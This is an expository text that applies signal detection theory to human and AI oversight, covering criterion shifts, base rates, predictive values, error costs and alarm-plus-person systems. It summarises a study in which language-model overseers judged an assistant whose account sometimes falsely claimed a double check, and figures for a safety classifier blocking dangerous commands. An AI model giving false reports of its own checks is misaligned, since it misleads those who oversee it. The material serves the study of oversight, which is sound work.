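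Another check is to shift the criterion deliberately and see whether d′ stays the same. Wixted gives the example of testing one person three times, with instructions to answer liberally, neutrally and conservatively. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with language models that judged whether people or AI had written a text. It varied the order of the two possible answers, and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Neither change should make the texts easier to tell apart.

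There is some evidence that people can hold a criterion steady. O'Brien and Feldman cite a 1971 experiment by Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky, in which participants decided from a person's height whether it belonged to a man or a woman. Their answers fitted a fixed cutoff better than one that varied at random. This is only weakly reassuring for oversight, where a shift lasts for hours and the overseer may become tired or bored, or nervous after a mistake.

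Measured d′ understates a person's ability if their criterion varies from case to case. If A's criterion varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the measured d′ would be about 1.53 instead of 2.17. Pooling people who have different criteria can also lower d′. A and B each have a d′ of 2.17, but averaging their rates gives 80% and 11.9%, which correspond to a d′ of 2.02. It is therefore better to calculate d′ for each person and then average, if each has seen enough cases.

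Some researchers try to avoid all these assumptions by using a measure called A′ (pronounced "A-prime"). It estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates. With *H* for the true-positive rate and *F* for the false-positive rate, and *H* at least as large as *F*, the formula is:

A′ = ½ + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / [4*H*(1 − *F*)]

*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), a paper on explanations from AI recommender systems, still calls A′ nonparametric, meaning it assumes no particular distribution. Wixted rejects that description for any measure that uses only one pair of rates. Many different curves pass through the single point that pair defines, so choosing one of them is an assumption, even if the researcher doesn't realize it.

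A′ can also change with readiness when ability stays the same, even if the standard model is exactly right. The curve that A and B share has a true area of 0.94, but A′ is 0.90 for A and 0.92 for B. On the same curve, it falls to 0.85 for an overseer who intervenes in 1% of sound cases and to 0.87 for one who intervenes in half of them. A single pair of rates can't test the model, so an evaluator without ratings should report both rates alongside d′ and c, and be wary of small differences in d′ between people whose criteria are far apart.

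### Oversight as error detection

Langer and colleagues argue that human oversight should be judged largely by how reliably people detect errors, because a person who doesn't notice an inaccurate or unfair output can't do anything about it. They propose using signal detection theory to study what makes people better at noticing errors and what makes them more inclined to report one. They group the possible influences into features of the task, the AI system and the person.

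Research on other kinds of detection suggests which parameter each influence should move. In a review of that work, *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) link the criterion to the costs of each type of error and to how common people believe the problem to be. Stronger evidence, closer attention and greater expertise should raise d′. By this reasoning, a display that puts the relevant evidence next to an AI's recommendation should raise d′, while a manager who complains about delays should raise c. Jakob and colleagues add that training people to notice cues makes sense if d′ is low, but correcting their beliefs about how often the problem occurs is more useful if the criterion is misplaced.

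This is straightforward for inaccurate outputs, because someone can usually establish the right answer. For unfair outputs, Langer and colleagues note that the evaluator first has to choose a standard of fairness. An AI system that approves loans for 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another is unfair if fairness means equal approval rates, but may be fair if it means treating people with the same repayment record alike. An overseer who consistently applies one standard could have a d′ near zero when scored by the other. The low score would reflect a disagreement about ethics rather than an inability to see what the system is doing.

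Unfairness may also be invisible in any single case, because a rejected applicant's file doesn't show how the system would have treated the same person had they belonged to another group.

Jakob and colleagues dealt with the problem by teaching participants a standard. In five studies, people looked at how employees had scored on three criteria. In most of the studies, a panel of supervisors had already decided who would get a pay rise, and participants had to flag decisions that might be biased. They first learned the rule that an average score above 3.5 deserved a rise, practising until they correctly predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions. They then judged 256 decisions, this time with names and photographs. In the first study, 64 of these broke the rule, always by disadvantaging women or favouring men.

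People were much more willing to flag a refusal than an award. Whether a decision was harmful had a large effect on the criterion but a small effect on d′. In a version of the story where employees were placed in one of two equally attractive departments, the difference in criterion almost disappeared.

The last study helps explain why. When participants made the pay decisions themselves, they tended to grant rises in doubtful cases, so refusals would have clashed with their own view of what was fair more often than approvals. People overseeing an AI system might likewise catch more unjust refusals than unjust approvals without being any better at recognising unjust refusals.

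The design is a good model for testing overseers, though these were human decisions and not an AI's. It measures whether people can spot departures from a taught merit rule, but not whether they can tell if a system discriminates, which requires looking at many cases together. In the third study, the decisions that broke the rule affected men and women equally, so there was no pattern of gender discrimination to find, but flagging one of them still counted as a hit.

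### Experiments with people

*Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2024) describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. One experiment varied what participants learned before they began, and the other varied how the information looked during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. This is encouraging for designers, because briefings and screen layouts are easy to change. Catching more errors is most valuable when it results from a higher d′, since a lower criterion would also make people reject more correct extractions.

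In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a study of 290 participants, Benk and Miller (2026) found that the ability to spot trouble and the readiness to act can change separately. Each person saw sets of 16 words and decided whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools that gave no recommendation.

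Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for those who received a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation. Both groups needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. The tools without a recommendation made no significant difference. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the designs were interchangeable.

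In this experiment a hit meant finding a theme, not catching the AI in a mistake, so a lower criterion doesn't mean that people were readier to overrule the AI. Each participant completed only 20 trials, which is few for estimating d′, so the experiment could have missed a small real difference. The criterion also isn't always stable, since it moved between the training and testing phases for people who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation.

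Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. The result does not establish this, because knowledgeable people could have the same average criterion as others and still respond less to recommendations. A test would need to compare how far the AI shifted the criterion in people with more and less knowledge, ideally using real experts instead of members of the public.

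Other studies also differ in what they count as a "hit". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. If a hit instead means rejecting incorrect advice, d′ stays the same but c changes sign, so a reader who overlooked the difference would mistake the most trusting people for the most suspicious.

Studies that report only the percentage of correct answers can leave the cause of a failure unclear. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds with help from an AI that got steadily worse. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first ten trials and always wrong in the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%.

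Every recommendation in the final block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of wrong recommendations that people overruled or avoided. With no correct recommendations to overrule, the block has no false-positive rate and therefore no d′. The experiment gives good reason to worry about relying on doctors to catch an AI's errors, since participants were less accurate with the failing AI than they were unaided. It doesn't show how much of the problem was difficulty recognising bad advice and how much was reluctance to contradict it.

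### Language models as overseers

Some organisations now use one language model to check another's work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection theory to five models in this role. No people took part as overseers, so the results may not carry over to human reviewers.

The researchers built 19 tasks from restaurant reviews. In each, a user wanted a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food and a low price, and an AI assistant recommended one. The recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the reviews shown always included one that exposed the fault. The overseer model then accepted or rejected the recommendation. Rejecting a faulty recommendation counted as a hit, and rejecting a correct one counted as an unnecessary intervention.

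The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work. The assistant gave no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of each requirement, or a detailed walkthrough with a claim that it had double-checked one of the requirements. This claim was false when the recommendation was faulty. The researchers also varied whether each review named the restaurant it described. Three runs of each combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

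When the account was confident, the overseer rejected more correct work but did not start accepting bad work. Across the five models, the true-positive rate was at least 99% with every type of account, and in 98% of the hits the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation broke. The figures below are for reviews without restaurant names.

| Overseer | Correct work rejected, no account | Correct work rejected, account claiming a double check |
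|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 22% and 26%, in unstated order | 30% and 37%, in the same order |

Longer accounts did not always lead to more wrongful rejections. Qwen3-Next rejected 98% of correct work after the detailed account, slightly more than after the longer one that claimed a double check. Adding restaurant names to the reviews reduced the 96% to 65%. Without the names, about 60% of wrongful rejections included the complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. This complaint disappeared when the names were added, but wrongful rejections by the three most affected models still rose as the accounts became more detailed.

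Chen and colleagues interpret the results as a shift in the criterion (c) that left discriminability (d′) intact. Averaged over the five models, c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. This interpretation fits Gemma 3 well, whose published figures imply a d′ of about 1.9 without an account and 2.2 with the most elaborate one.

It is less secure for Qwen3-Next, the most susceptible model. Its rejection rates and criteria imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7, because the model rejected 96% of correct work and seemingly all faulty work, and so hardly distinguished between them. The fall could be an artefact of the small number of cases. The model judged 57 faulty recommendations in each condition, and rejecting all 57 is consistent with a true-positive rate of either 99% or 99.99%, which give very different values of d′. For d′ to have stayed at 2.2, the model would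 have had to miss only about one faulty recommendation in 20,000.

Testing less visible errors, as Chen and colleagues suggest, would settle the matter by producing some misses. The overseers' confidence ratings, collected on a scale from 0 to 100, could also help. If Qwen3-Next was more confident when it rejected faulty work than when it rejected correct work, an ROC curve drawn from those ratings would show that it could still tell the two apart.

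## How the base rate changes what an alarm or an intervention is worth

Two people with the same d′ and the same criterion can have very different records, because most of their interventions will be justified in a workplace where hazards are common and unnecessary in one where hazards are rare. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference.

### From error rates to predictive values

Let *p* be the base rate. True alarms then make up *p* × true-positive rate of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate. The positive predictive value is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

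positive predictive value = (*p* × true-positive rate) / [*p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate]

The same formula applies to a person's interventions. The table below shows the results over 10,000 cases for an alarm with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Base rate | Cases requiring action | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
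|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the second row and the last, because nearly all the cases are sound in both. The predictive value falls sharply because there are fewer hazards to find.

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 90/5, or 18. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, a probability of 15%. An alarm is still probably false, but it is still useful because the 585 cases with alarms contain 90 of the 100 hazards, leaving only 10 among the other 9,415.

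At a base rate of 1%, half the alarms would be true only if the true-positive rate were 99 times the false-positive rate, instead of 18 times. An alarm with a true-positive rate of 90% would then need a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. Matthews (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a positive result is probably wrong if the test's false-positive rate and miss rate are both higher than the base rate. In the 1,000-case example, the overseer's false-positive rate of 5% and miss rate of 30% were both higher than the base rate of 2%, and only 22% of the interventions were justified.

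Anthropic's command classifier does much better. It blocked 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of ordinary ones, a ratio of about 208. But dangerous commands may be very rare. If 1 command in 100 were dangerous, 68% of the classifier's blocks would be justified. That share would fall to 17% at 1 in 1,000 and 2% at 1 in 10,000.

### Collision warnings and intrusion detection

Human-factors researchers used this arithmetic in the 1990s to explain why good warning systems give so many false alarms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that even a very discriminating detector with a strict threshold often has a low predictive value, because danger is usually unlikely. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the argument to cars. Radar and detection algorithms were improving, but collisions are so rare that only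 a small proportion of warnings would precede a real collision.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives figures from an analysis of a warning system that detects 99.9% of hazards and has a false-positive rate of 5.9%. If 1 situation in 1,000 is hazardous, only about 1 alarm in 60 is true.

A low predictive value can result from a deliberate and reasonable choice. The system in this example has a d′ of 4.65, more than twice that of the overseer in the 1,000-case example. Under the standard model, if its designers raised the threshold enough to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, nearly half the alarms would be true, but the system would miss 59 hazards in every 1,000 instead of 1. The National Research Council explains that air traffic systems have low thresholds because failing to warn of a collision is so serious.

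*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about software that looks for attackers on a computer network. Its example is a small installation with 1,000,000 log records and 2 intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects about 10 records, so Axelsson treats every 10 records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

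| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Intrusions detected | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 2% |

Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% adds only 9 percentage points to the predictive value, while the change in the false-positive rate makes the alarm almost worthless. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times his target of 1 in 100,000, although a few came close.

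He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption and that his unit of 10 records was debatable. The unit matters less than it seems, because the predictive value depends on the number of true and false alarms per day. With 100 records per event, there would be 10,000 events a day, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce one false alarm a day. An evaluator can therefore calculate the predictive value for continuous monitoring without dividing time into artificial cases.

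### Which summary figures change with the base rate

Some common measures of performance depend on the base rate. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) kept the true-positive and false-positive rates the same and changed only the mix of cases. Of the 22 measures they tested, 11 changed and 11 didn't. The table below applies the same test to several measures, using the alarm with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

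| Measure | Base rate 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 67% | 15% | 1.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
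| d′ | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Youden's index | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

F1, which is popular in machine learning, combines the true-positive rate with the positive predictive value. It equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + unnecessary interventions). The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the decisions match the cases that required action. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares of correct decisions, one for cases that required action and one for cases that did not. Youden's index is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

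The measures in the lower half of the table stay constant because they depend only on the two rates, which the table holds fixed. A real person's rates might change if hazards became rarer. If one study reports an F1 of 0.92 and another reports 0.26, but their tests had different base rates, the two groups of overseers may have performed equally well.

Researchers disagree about which measure to use when hazards are rare. Some argue that the area under the ROC curve is misleading because a detector can have a high area and still produce mostly false alarms. They prefer the area under a curve of positive predictive value against true-positive rate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reply in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the ROC area measures only how well a model separates the two kinds of case, and does so correctly at any base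 rate. The alternative gives lower values for rare events because it measures something else. They agree that no ROC area is enough to call a model useful.

A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate also seems better for comparing overseers who took different tests, while the predictive value seems better for estimating how much of a workplace's time needless interruptions will take up.

### Carrying a test result into the workplace

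A test with a realistic base rate of 1% would need 10,000 cases to include 100 threats. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), a guide for people who buy military and security detection systems, suggests a test that needs fewer cases. Half of them contain a threat, and the evaluator calculates the predictive values from the rates measured in the test and the base rate expected in the field.

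Suppose the overseer from the 1,000-case example takes a test with 100 hazardous cases and 100 sound ones, and again intervenes in 70% of the hazardous cases and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Test, 50% base rate | Field, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 10,000 |
| Hits | 70 | 70 |
| Misses | 30 | 30 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 5 | 495 |
| Correct non-interventions | 95 | 9,405 |
| Positive predictive value | 93% | 12% |
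| Negative predictive value | 76% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 94.8% |

In the field there would be about seven unnecessary interventions for every hit, whereas a manager who read only the test's predictive value would expect about one for every 14 hits.

The calculation assumes that the overseer's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in both settings. This is more plausible for a machine with a fixed threshold than for a person, because people tend to intervene less readily when hazards are rare. If the overseer kept a d′ of 2.17 but became more reluctant to intervene, with a criterion of 1.24, the true-positive rate in the field would be 44% and the false-positive rate 1%. The overseer would then make 44 hits and 99 unnecessary interventions, giving a predictive value of 31%. The evaluator, who forecast 12%, would have overestimated the number of unnecessary interventions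 and underestimated the number of misses, since the overseer would miss 56 hazards instead of 30. The calculation also assumes that hazards are as difficult to spot in the test as in the field.

The base rate in the field is usually a rough estimate as well. Cazares suggests estimating it from historical records or intelligence, and warns that it can vary with time and place. If the true rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, the overseer's predictive value would be 7%, and at 2% it would be 22%. It is therefore better to report the predictive value for a range of plausible base rates.

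### The best criterion for a given base rate and set of costs

The base rate also affects how readily an overseer should intervene. Suppose that the evidence in one case puts the probability of a hazard at *P*. If there is a hazard, intervening gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If there is none, intervening gives up the value of a correct non-intervention and incurs the cost of an unnecessary one. Intervening is therefore worthwhile when:

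*P* × (value of hit + cost of miss) > (1 − *P*) × (value of correct non-intervention + cost of unnecessary intervention)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard, *P*/(1 − *P*), are the base-rate odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more common the evidence is in hazardous cases than in sound ones. Rearranging the inequality gives β*, the likelihood ratio above which the overseer should act:

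β* = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(value of correct non-intervention + cost of unnecessary intervention) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

In the standard model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is zero at the midpoint between the two distributions and rises by d′ for each standard deviation above it. The best criterion is therefore:

c* = ln β* / d′

An overseer who only wants to minimize errors treats a miss and an unnecessary intervention as equally bad. In the 1,000-case example, with a base rate of 2%, β* is then 0.98/0.02, or 49. With a d′ of 2.17, the best criterion is 1.79. Using it, the overseer would catch only 24% of hazards and intervene in 0.2% of sound cases, but would be right in 98.3% of all cases, the highest accuracy available to that person.

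If a miss is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, β* is 1 and the best criterion is 0. The overseer should then catch 86% of hazards and intervene in 14% of sound cases. The table shows other ratios, counting correct decisions as neutral. The last column repeats the calculation for a workplace where hazards are a tenth as common.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of an unnecessary intervention | Best criterion, base rate 2% | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Best true-positive rate, base rate 0.2% |
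|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.2% | 24% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.6% | 51% | 15% |
| 15 | 0.55 | 5% | 71% | 30% |
| 49 | 0 | 14% | 86% | 51% |
| 100 | −0.33 | 22% | 92% | 63% |

An overseer with good judgment can thus still have a low true-positive rate. If a miss is 15 times as bad as an interruption and only 1 case in 500 requires action, an ideal overseer with this d′ would miss 70% of hazards. An employer who finds that unacceptable either thinks a miss is more than 15 times as bad or needs to raise d′.

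The formula also works in reverse. The overseer's actual criterion of 0.56 would be the best one if a miss were about 15 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. Overseer B from the previous section, who had the same d′ but intervened more readily, behaved as if the ratio were about 75. These ratios reflect the overseers' values only if the overseers know the base rate. If the first overseer wrongly believed that 5% of cases were hazardous, the same criterion would imply a ratio of about 6. To tell whether someone is too tolerant of misses or mistaken about the base rate, an evaluator has to ask them how common they think hazards are.

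Choosing a criterion to maximise balanced accuracy or Youden's index implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of an unnecessary intervention. Both measures are highest when the criterion is 0, which is the best choice only if that ratio equals the odds against a hazard. This treats a miss as 49 times as costly as an unnecessary intervention at a base rate of 2%, and 499 times as costly at 0.2%. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) uses decision theory to show more generally that no fixed set of costs corresponds to balanced accuracy or the Matthews correlation, although one does for accuracy and for the true-positive rate. A fixed set of costs can still be wrong, since accuracy treats both errors as equally costly and the true-positive rate gives unnecessary interventions no cost.

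### When nobody agrees on the costs

People may not know how bad each kind of error is, or they may disagree. A hospital manager, a surgeon and a patient may have quite different views of an unnecessary operation, for example. Van Calster and colleagues accept that these judgements differ between patients, clinicians and health systems. They recommend asking experts for a range of values and evaluating performance across it.

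For example, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common rule is to choose advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%. Surgeons who follow this rule accept up to 9 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, which implies that the benefit of a necessary operation is 9 times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to benefit-to-harm ratios from 19 down to 1.5.

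An overseer's positive predictive value can be much higher than the threshold at which they intervene. A cost ratio of 15 means intervening whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds about 6%, but the overseer in the example had a predictive value of 22% because most of their interventions were in cases well above that threshold. The 22% therefore doesn't show that the overseer considered a hit worth at most three or four interruptions.

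Once people have taken a test, their error counts are enough to compare them over a range of costs. The original overseer, A, had 6 misses and 49 unnecessary interventions, while B had 2 and 184. The table gives the total cost of errors per 1,000 cases, measured in unnecessary interventions, for A, B and the two policies that require no judgment: always intervening and never intervening.

| Cost ratio | Never intervene | Overseer A | Overseer B | Always intervene |
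|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 55 | 186 | 980 |
| 10 | 200 | 109 | 204 | 980 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 349 | 284 | 980 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 3,049 | 1,184 | 980 |

A is the best of the four when the ratio is between 3.5 and about 34, and B is the best from about 34 to 398. If everyone puts the ratio between 5 and 30, they can agree on A without agreeing on the exact ratio. If their estimates range from 10 to 100, the choice between A and B depends on whose values count, which statistics can't resolve.

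The ranges also depend on the base rate. If only 0.2% of cases required action, A would be better than B up to a ratio of about 344. A policy that makes sense in a unit with many hazards may therefore be far too cautious in one with few, even if everyone agrees on how bad each kind of error is.

A more serious difficulty is that harms may not add up linearly. The hundredth interruption of the day may do more harm than the first, for example by making people slower to respond to later alarms. Hazards also vary in severity, so an average harm per miss could hide a rare catastrophe. An evaluator can calculate the harm separately for each type of hazard, but this requires enough cases of each.

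### Adding a second check

If one check produces too many false alarms, a second check of the flagged cases can remove most of the false ones. Cazares, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, illustrates this with invented figures for air cargo. A cheap system screens 10,100 items, and a more expensive one examines only those the first flags. An item counts as a threat only if both flag it.

| | First system | Second system | Both in sequence |
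|---|---|---|---|
| Items examined | 10,100 | 590 | 10,100 |
| Threats among them | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Threats detected | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| False alarms | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 81% | 81% |

The second system is only slightly better than the first. Its predictive value is much higher mainly because 15% of the items it examines are threats, compared with 1% of those reaching the first. If it screened all 10,100 items by itself at the same rates, it would detect 98 threats and raise 400 false alarms, giving a predictive value of 20%.

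However, the true-positive rate is lower, because the second system never examines the 10 threats that the first one missed, and it misses 2 more. An airport that was more worried about misses could instead use the second system to examine the 9,510 items that the first one passed, and treat an alarm from either system as a threat. If the second system's rates were the same for those items, the two together would miss almost no threats but would raise about 880 false alarms, and only 10% of all alarms would be true.

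These calculations use the second system's rates on the items it examines. Evaluators often test two checks separately and multiply the results, which is correct only if the checks' errors are independent. A reviewer who looks for the same suspicious words as the software will tend to repeat its false alarms. If the second check is an exact copy of the first, the predictive value stays at 15%.

Repeated alarms from a single system can also serve as a second check. In intrusion detection, acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring every alarm makes the system pointless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead. With a base rate of 0.1% and the alarm from the first table, one alarm about a user raises the probability of an intrusion to 1.8%. A second independent alarm would raise it to 24%, and a third to 85%. But waiting gives an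 intruder more time, and alarms about the same user are seldom fully independent, since an unusual but innocent habit could set off all three.

A person who reviews only flagged cases is like the second cargo system. If 15% of the cases they see require action, a far larger share of their interventions will be justified than if they monitored everything, even with the same d′ and criterion. A difference in predictive value between this reviewer and someone who monitors all cases would mostly reflect the difference in base rates.

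## Measuring a person and an alarm together

Many overseers work with an alarm but can also intervene when it is silent. A miss can then happen because the alarm failed to sound or because the person dismissed it, and a table of four outcomes counts both as the same error. Splitting each outcome by whether the alarm sounded gives eight cells, so an evaluator can score the alarm and the person separately.

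### The eight-cell table

Suppose 2% of 100,000 cases require action. An alarm sounds in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the others. When it sounds, the person intervenes in 80% of the cases that require action and 20% of those that don't. When it is silent, the person intervenes in 10% of the cases that require action and 1% of those that don't.

| Case | Alarm | Person intervenes | Person does not intervene | Total |
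|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requires action** | sounds | 1,440 | 360 | 1,800 |
| **Requires action** | silent | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **Does not require action** | sounds | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| **Does not require action** | silent | 882 | 87,318 | 88,200 |

The pair's rates are averages of the person's rates with and without an alarm, weighted by how often the alarm sounds:

true-positive rate = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%

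false-positive rate = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.9%

Only 16% of the alarms are true, but 34% of the pair's interventions are justified.

The eight cells also show where to look for improvement. Of the 540 misses, 360 came after the alarm sounded. Even with an alarm that caught every hazard, there would be 400 misses if the person responded to it in the same way.

Adding the person doubled the predictive value because the pair acts less readily than the alarm alone. The pair is no better at telling hazards from sound cases, with a d′ of 2.51 against the alarm's 2.56. Under the standard model, the alarm alone would have caught 75% of hazards if engineers had raised its threshold until its false-positive rate was 2.9%.

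### Setting the alarm for the pair

Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best balance between detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the person as a single detection system and found that this threshold does not give the best joint performance.

To illustrate their result with the example, suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. The best threshold for the alarm alone then gives a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 2.9%. The table shows the weighted total of errors per 1,000 cases, counting each miss as 10 unnecessary interventions, if the person's response rates stay the same at both thresholds.

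| Alarm's true-positive and false-positive rates | Alarm acts alone | Person responds to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 118 | 82 |
| 75% and 2.9% | 79 | 91 |

The stricter alarm is better on its own, but the looser one is better with this person, who filters out most false alarms and rarely notices a hazard without an alarm. The stricter alarm could be better with a different person, because frequent alarms take up time and may make people respond less. Sorkin and Woods therefore advise designers to consider the operator's workload when setting the alarm.

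The person's threshold matters too. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, explain that someone with an alarm should use two thresholds, requiring less evidence after an alarm and more during silence. If β* is the best likelihood ratio for acting without an alarm, the best ratios with one are:

after an alarm: β* × (alarm's false-positive rate / alarm's true-positive rate)

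during silence: β* × (1 − alarm's false-positive rate) / (1 − alarm's true-positive rate)

With the 90% and 10% alarm, the person should divide β* by 9 after an alarm and multiply it by 9 when the alarm is silent. The second threshold is therefore 81 times the first, regardless of the costs of errors or the person's ability. The person in the example behaves as if it were only about 7 times the first, and so gives the alarm far too little weight. With the recommended thresholds and the same ability to judge cases, the pair would catch 80% of hazards and intervene in 3.2% of sound cases. The cost would fall from 82 to 72, lower than the best alarm could achieve alone.

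Even when a person and an alarm are perfectly adjusted to each other, they may do little better together than the better of the two alone. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that if each has a d′ of 1, they can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, they can reach at most about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. Both calculations are for an alarm and a person that use independent information.

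The gain from combining a person and an alarm is smaller if they share information, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. If two sources each have a d′ of 1 and an overseer sees the full evidence from both instead of just an alarm, the best joint d′ is √(2/(1 + *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the sources' errors. This is 1.41 if the errors are independent, 1.15 if *r* is 0.5 and 1 if the errors are identical. A reviewer who reads the same log as the alarm software may therefore add less than a slightly worse reviewer who looks at different evidence.

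People often fall short of even these modest limits. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants gave too little weight to good aids and too much to poor ones. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and reported a confidence level. Together, person and aid performed almost as badly as the least efficient models of how people might combine the information, and used it less well than pairs of people did.

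### Compliance and reliance

Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when it is silent. The simplest measure of compliance is the share of alarms after which the person intervenes. In the example, this is 3,400 out of 11,600, or 29%. For reliance, it is the share of silent cases in which the person does nothing, here 87,498 out of 88,400, or 99%.

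Both percentages are easy to misread. The compliance rate depends on the share of alarms that are true, since the person responds to 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. If half of all cases required action, the same behaviour would give a compliance rate of 74%. The 99% reliance rate may have little to do with the alarm, because people leave most cases alone anyway.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, avoid both problems by measuring how far the alarm moves the person's criterion, *c*, from its value without an alarm:

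compliance = *c* without an alarm system − *c* after an alarm

reliance = *c* during silence − *c* without an alarm system

Suppose the person in the example would intervene in 40% of hazards and 4% of sound cases without an alarm system, which gives a criterion *c* of 1.00. The criterion is 0 after an alarm and 1.80 during silence, so compliance is 1.00 and reliance is 0.80. A value of zero for either measure would mean the alarm's signal had no effect on the person's readiness to act. The method requires a test without the alarm, and enough hazards and sound cases both after alarms and during silence.

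### Do false alarms also reduce reliance?

In theory, compliance depends only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence is safe. False alarms would then reduce compliance without affecting reliance, and misses would reduce reliance without affecting compliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures.

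Half of the 80 scored trials contained a failure. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. Two other groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials, but one aid's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses. The table gives the share of trials in which students reported a failure.

| Trial | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, failure | 96% | 93% | 100% |
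| Alarm, no failure | no such trials | 35% | no such trials |
| Silence, failure | no such trials | no such trials | 95% |
| Silence, no failure | 7% | 8% | 18% |
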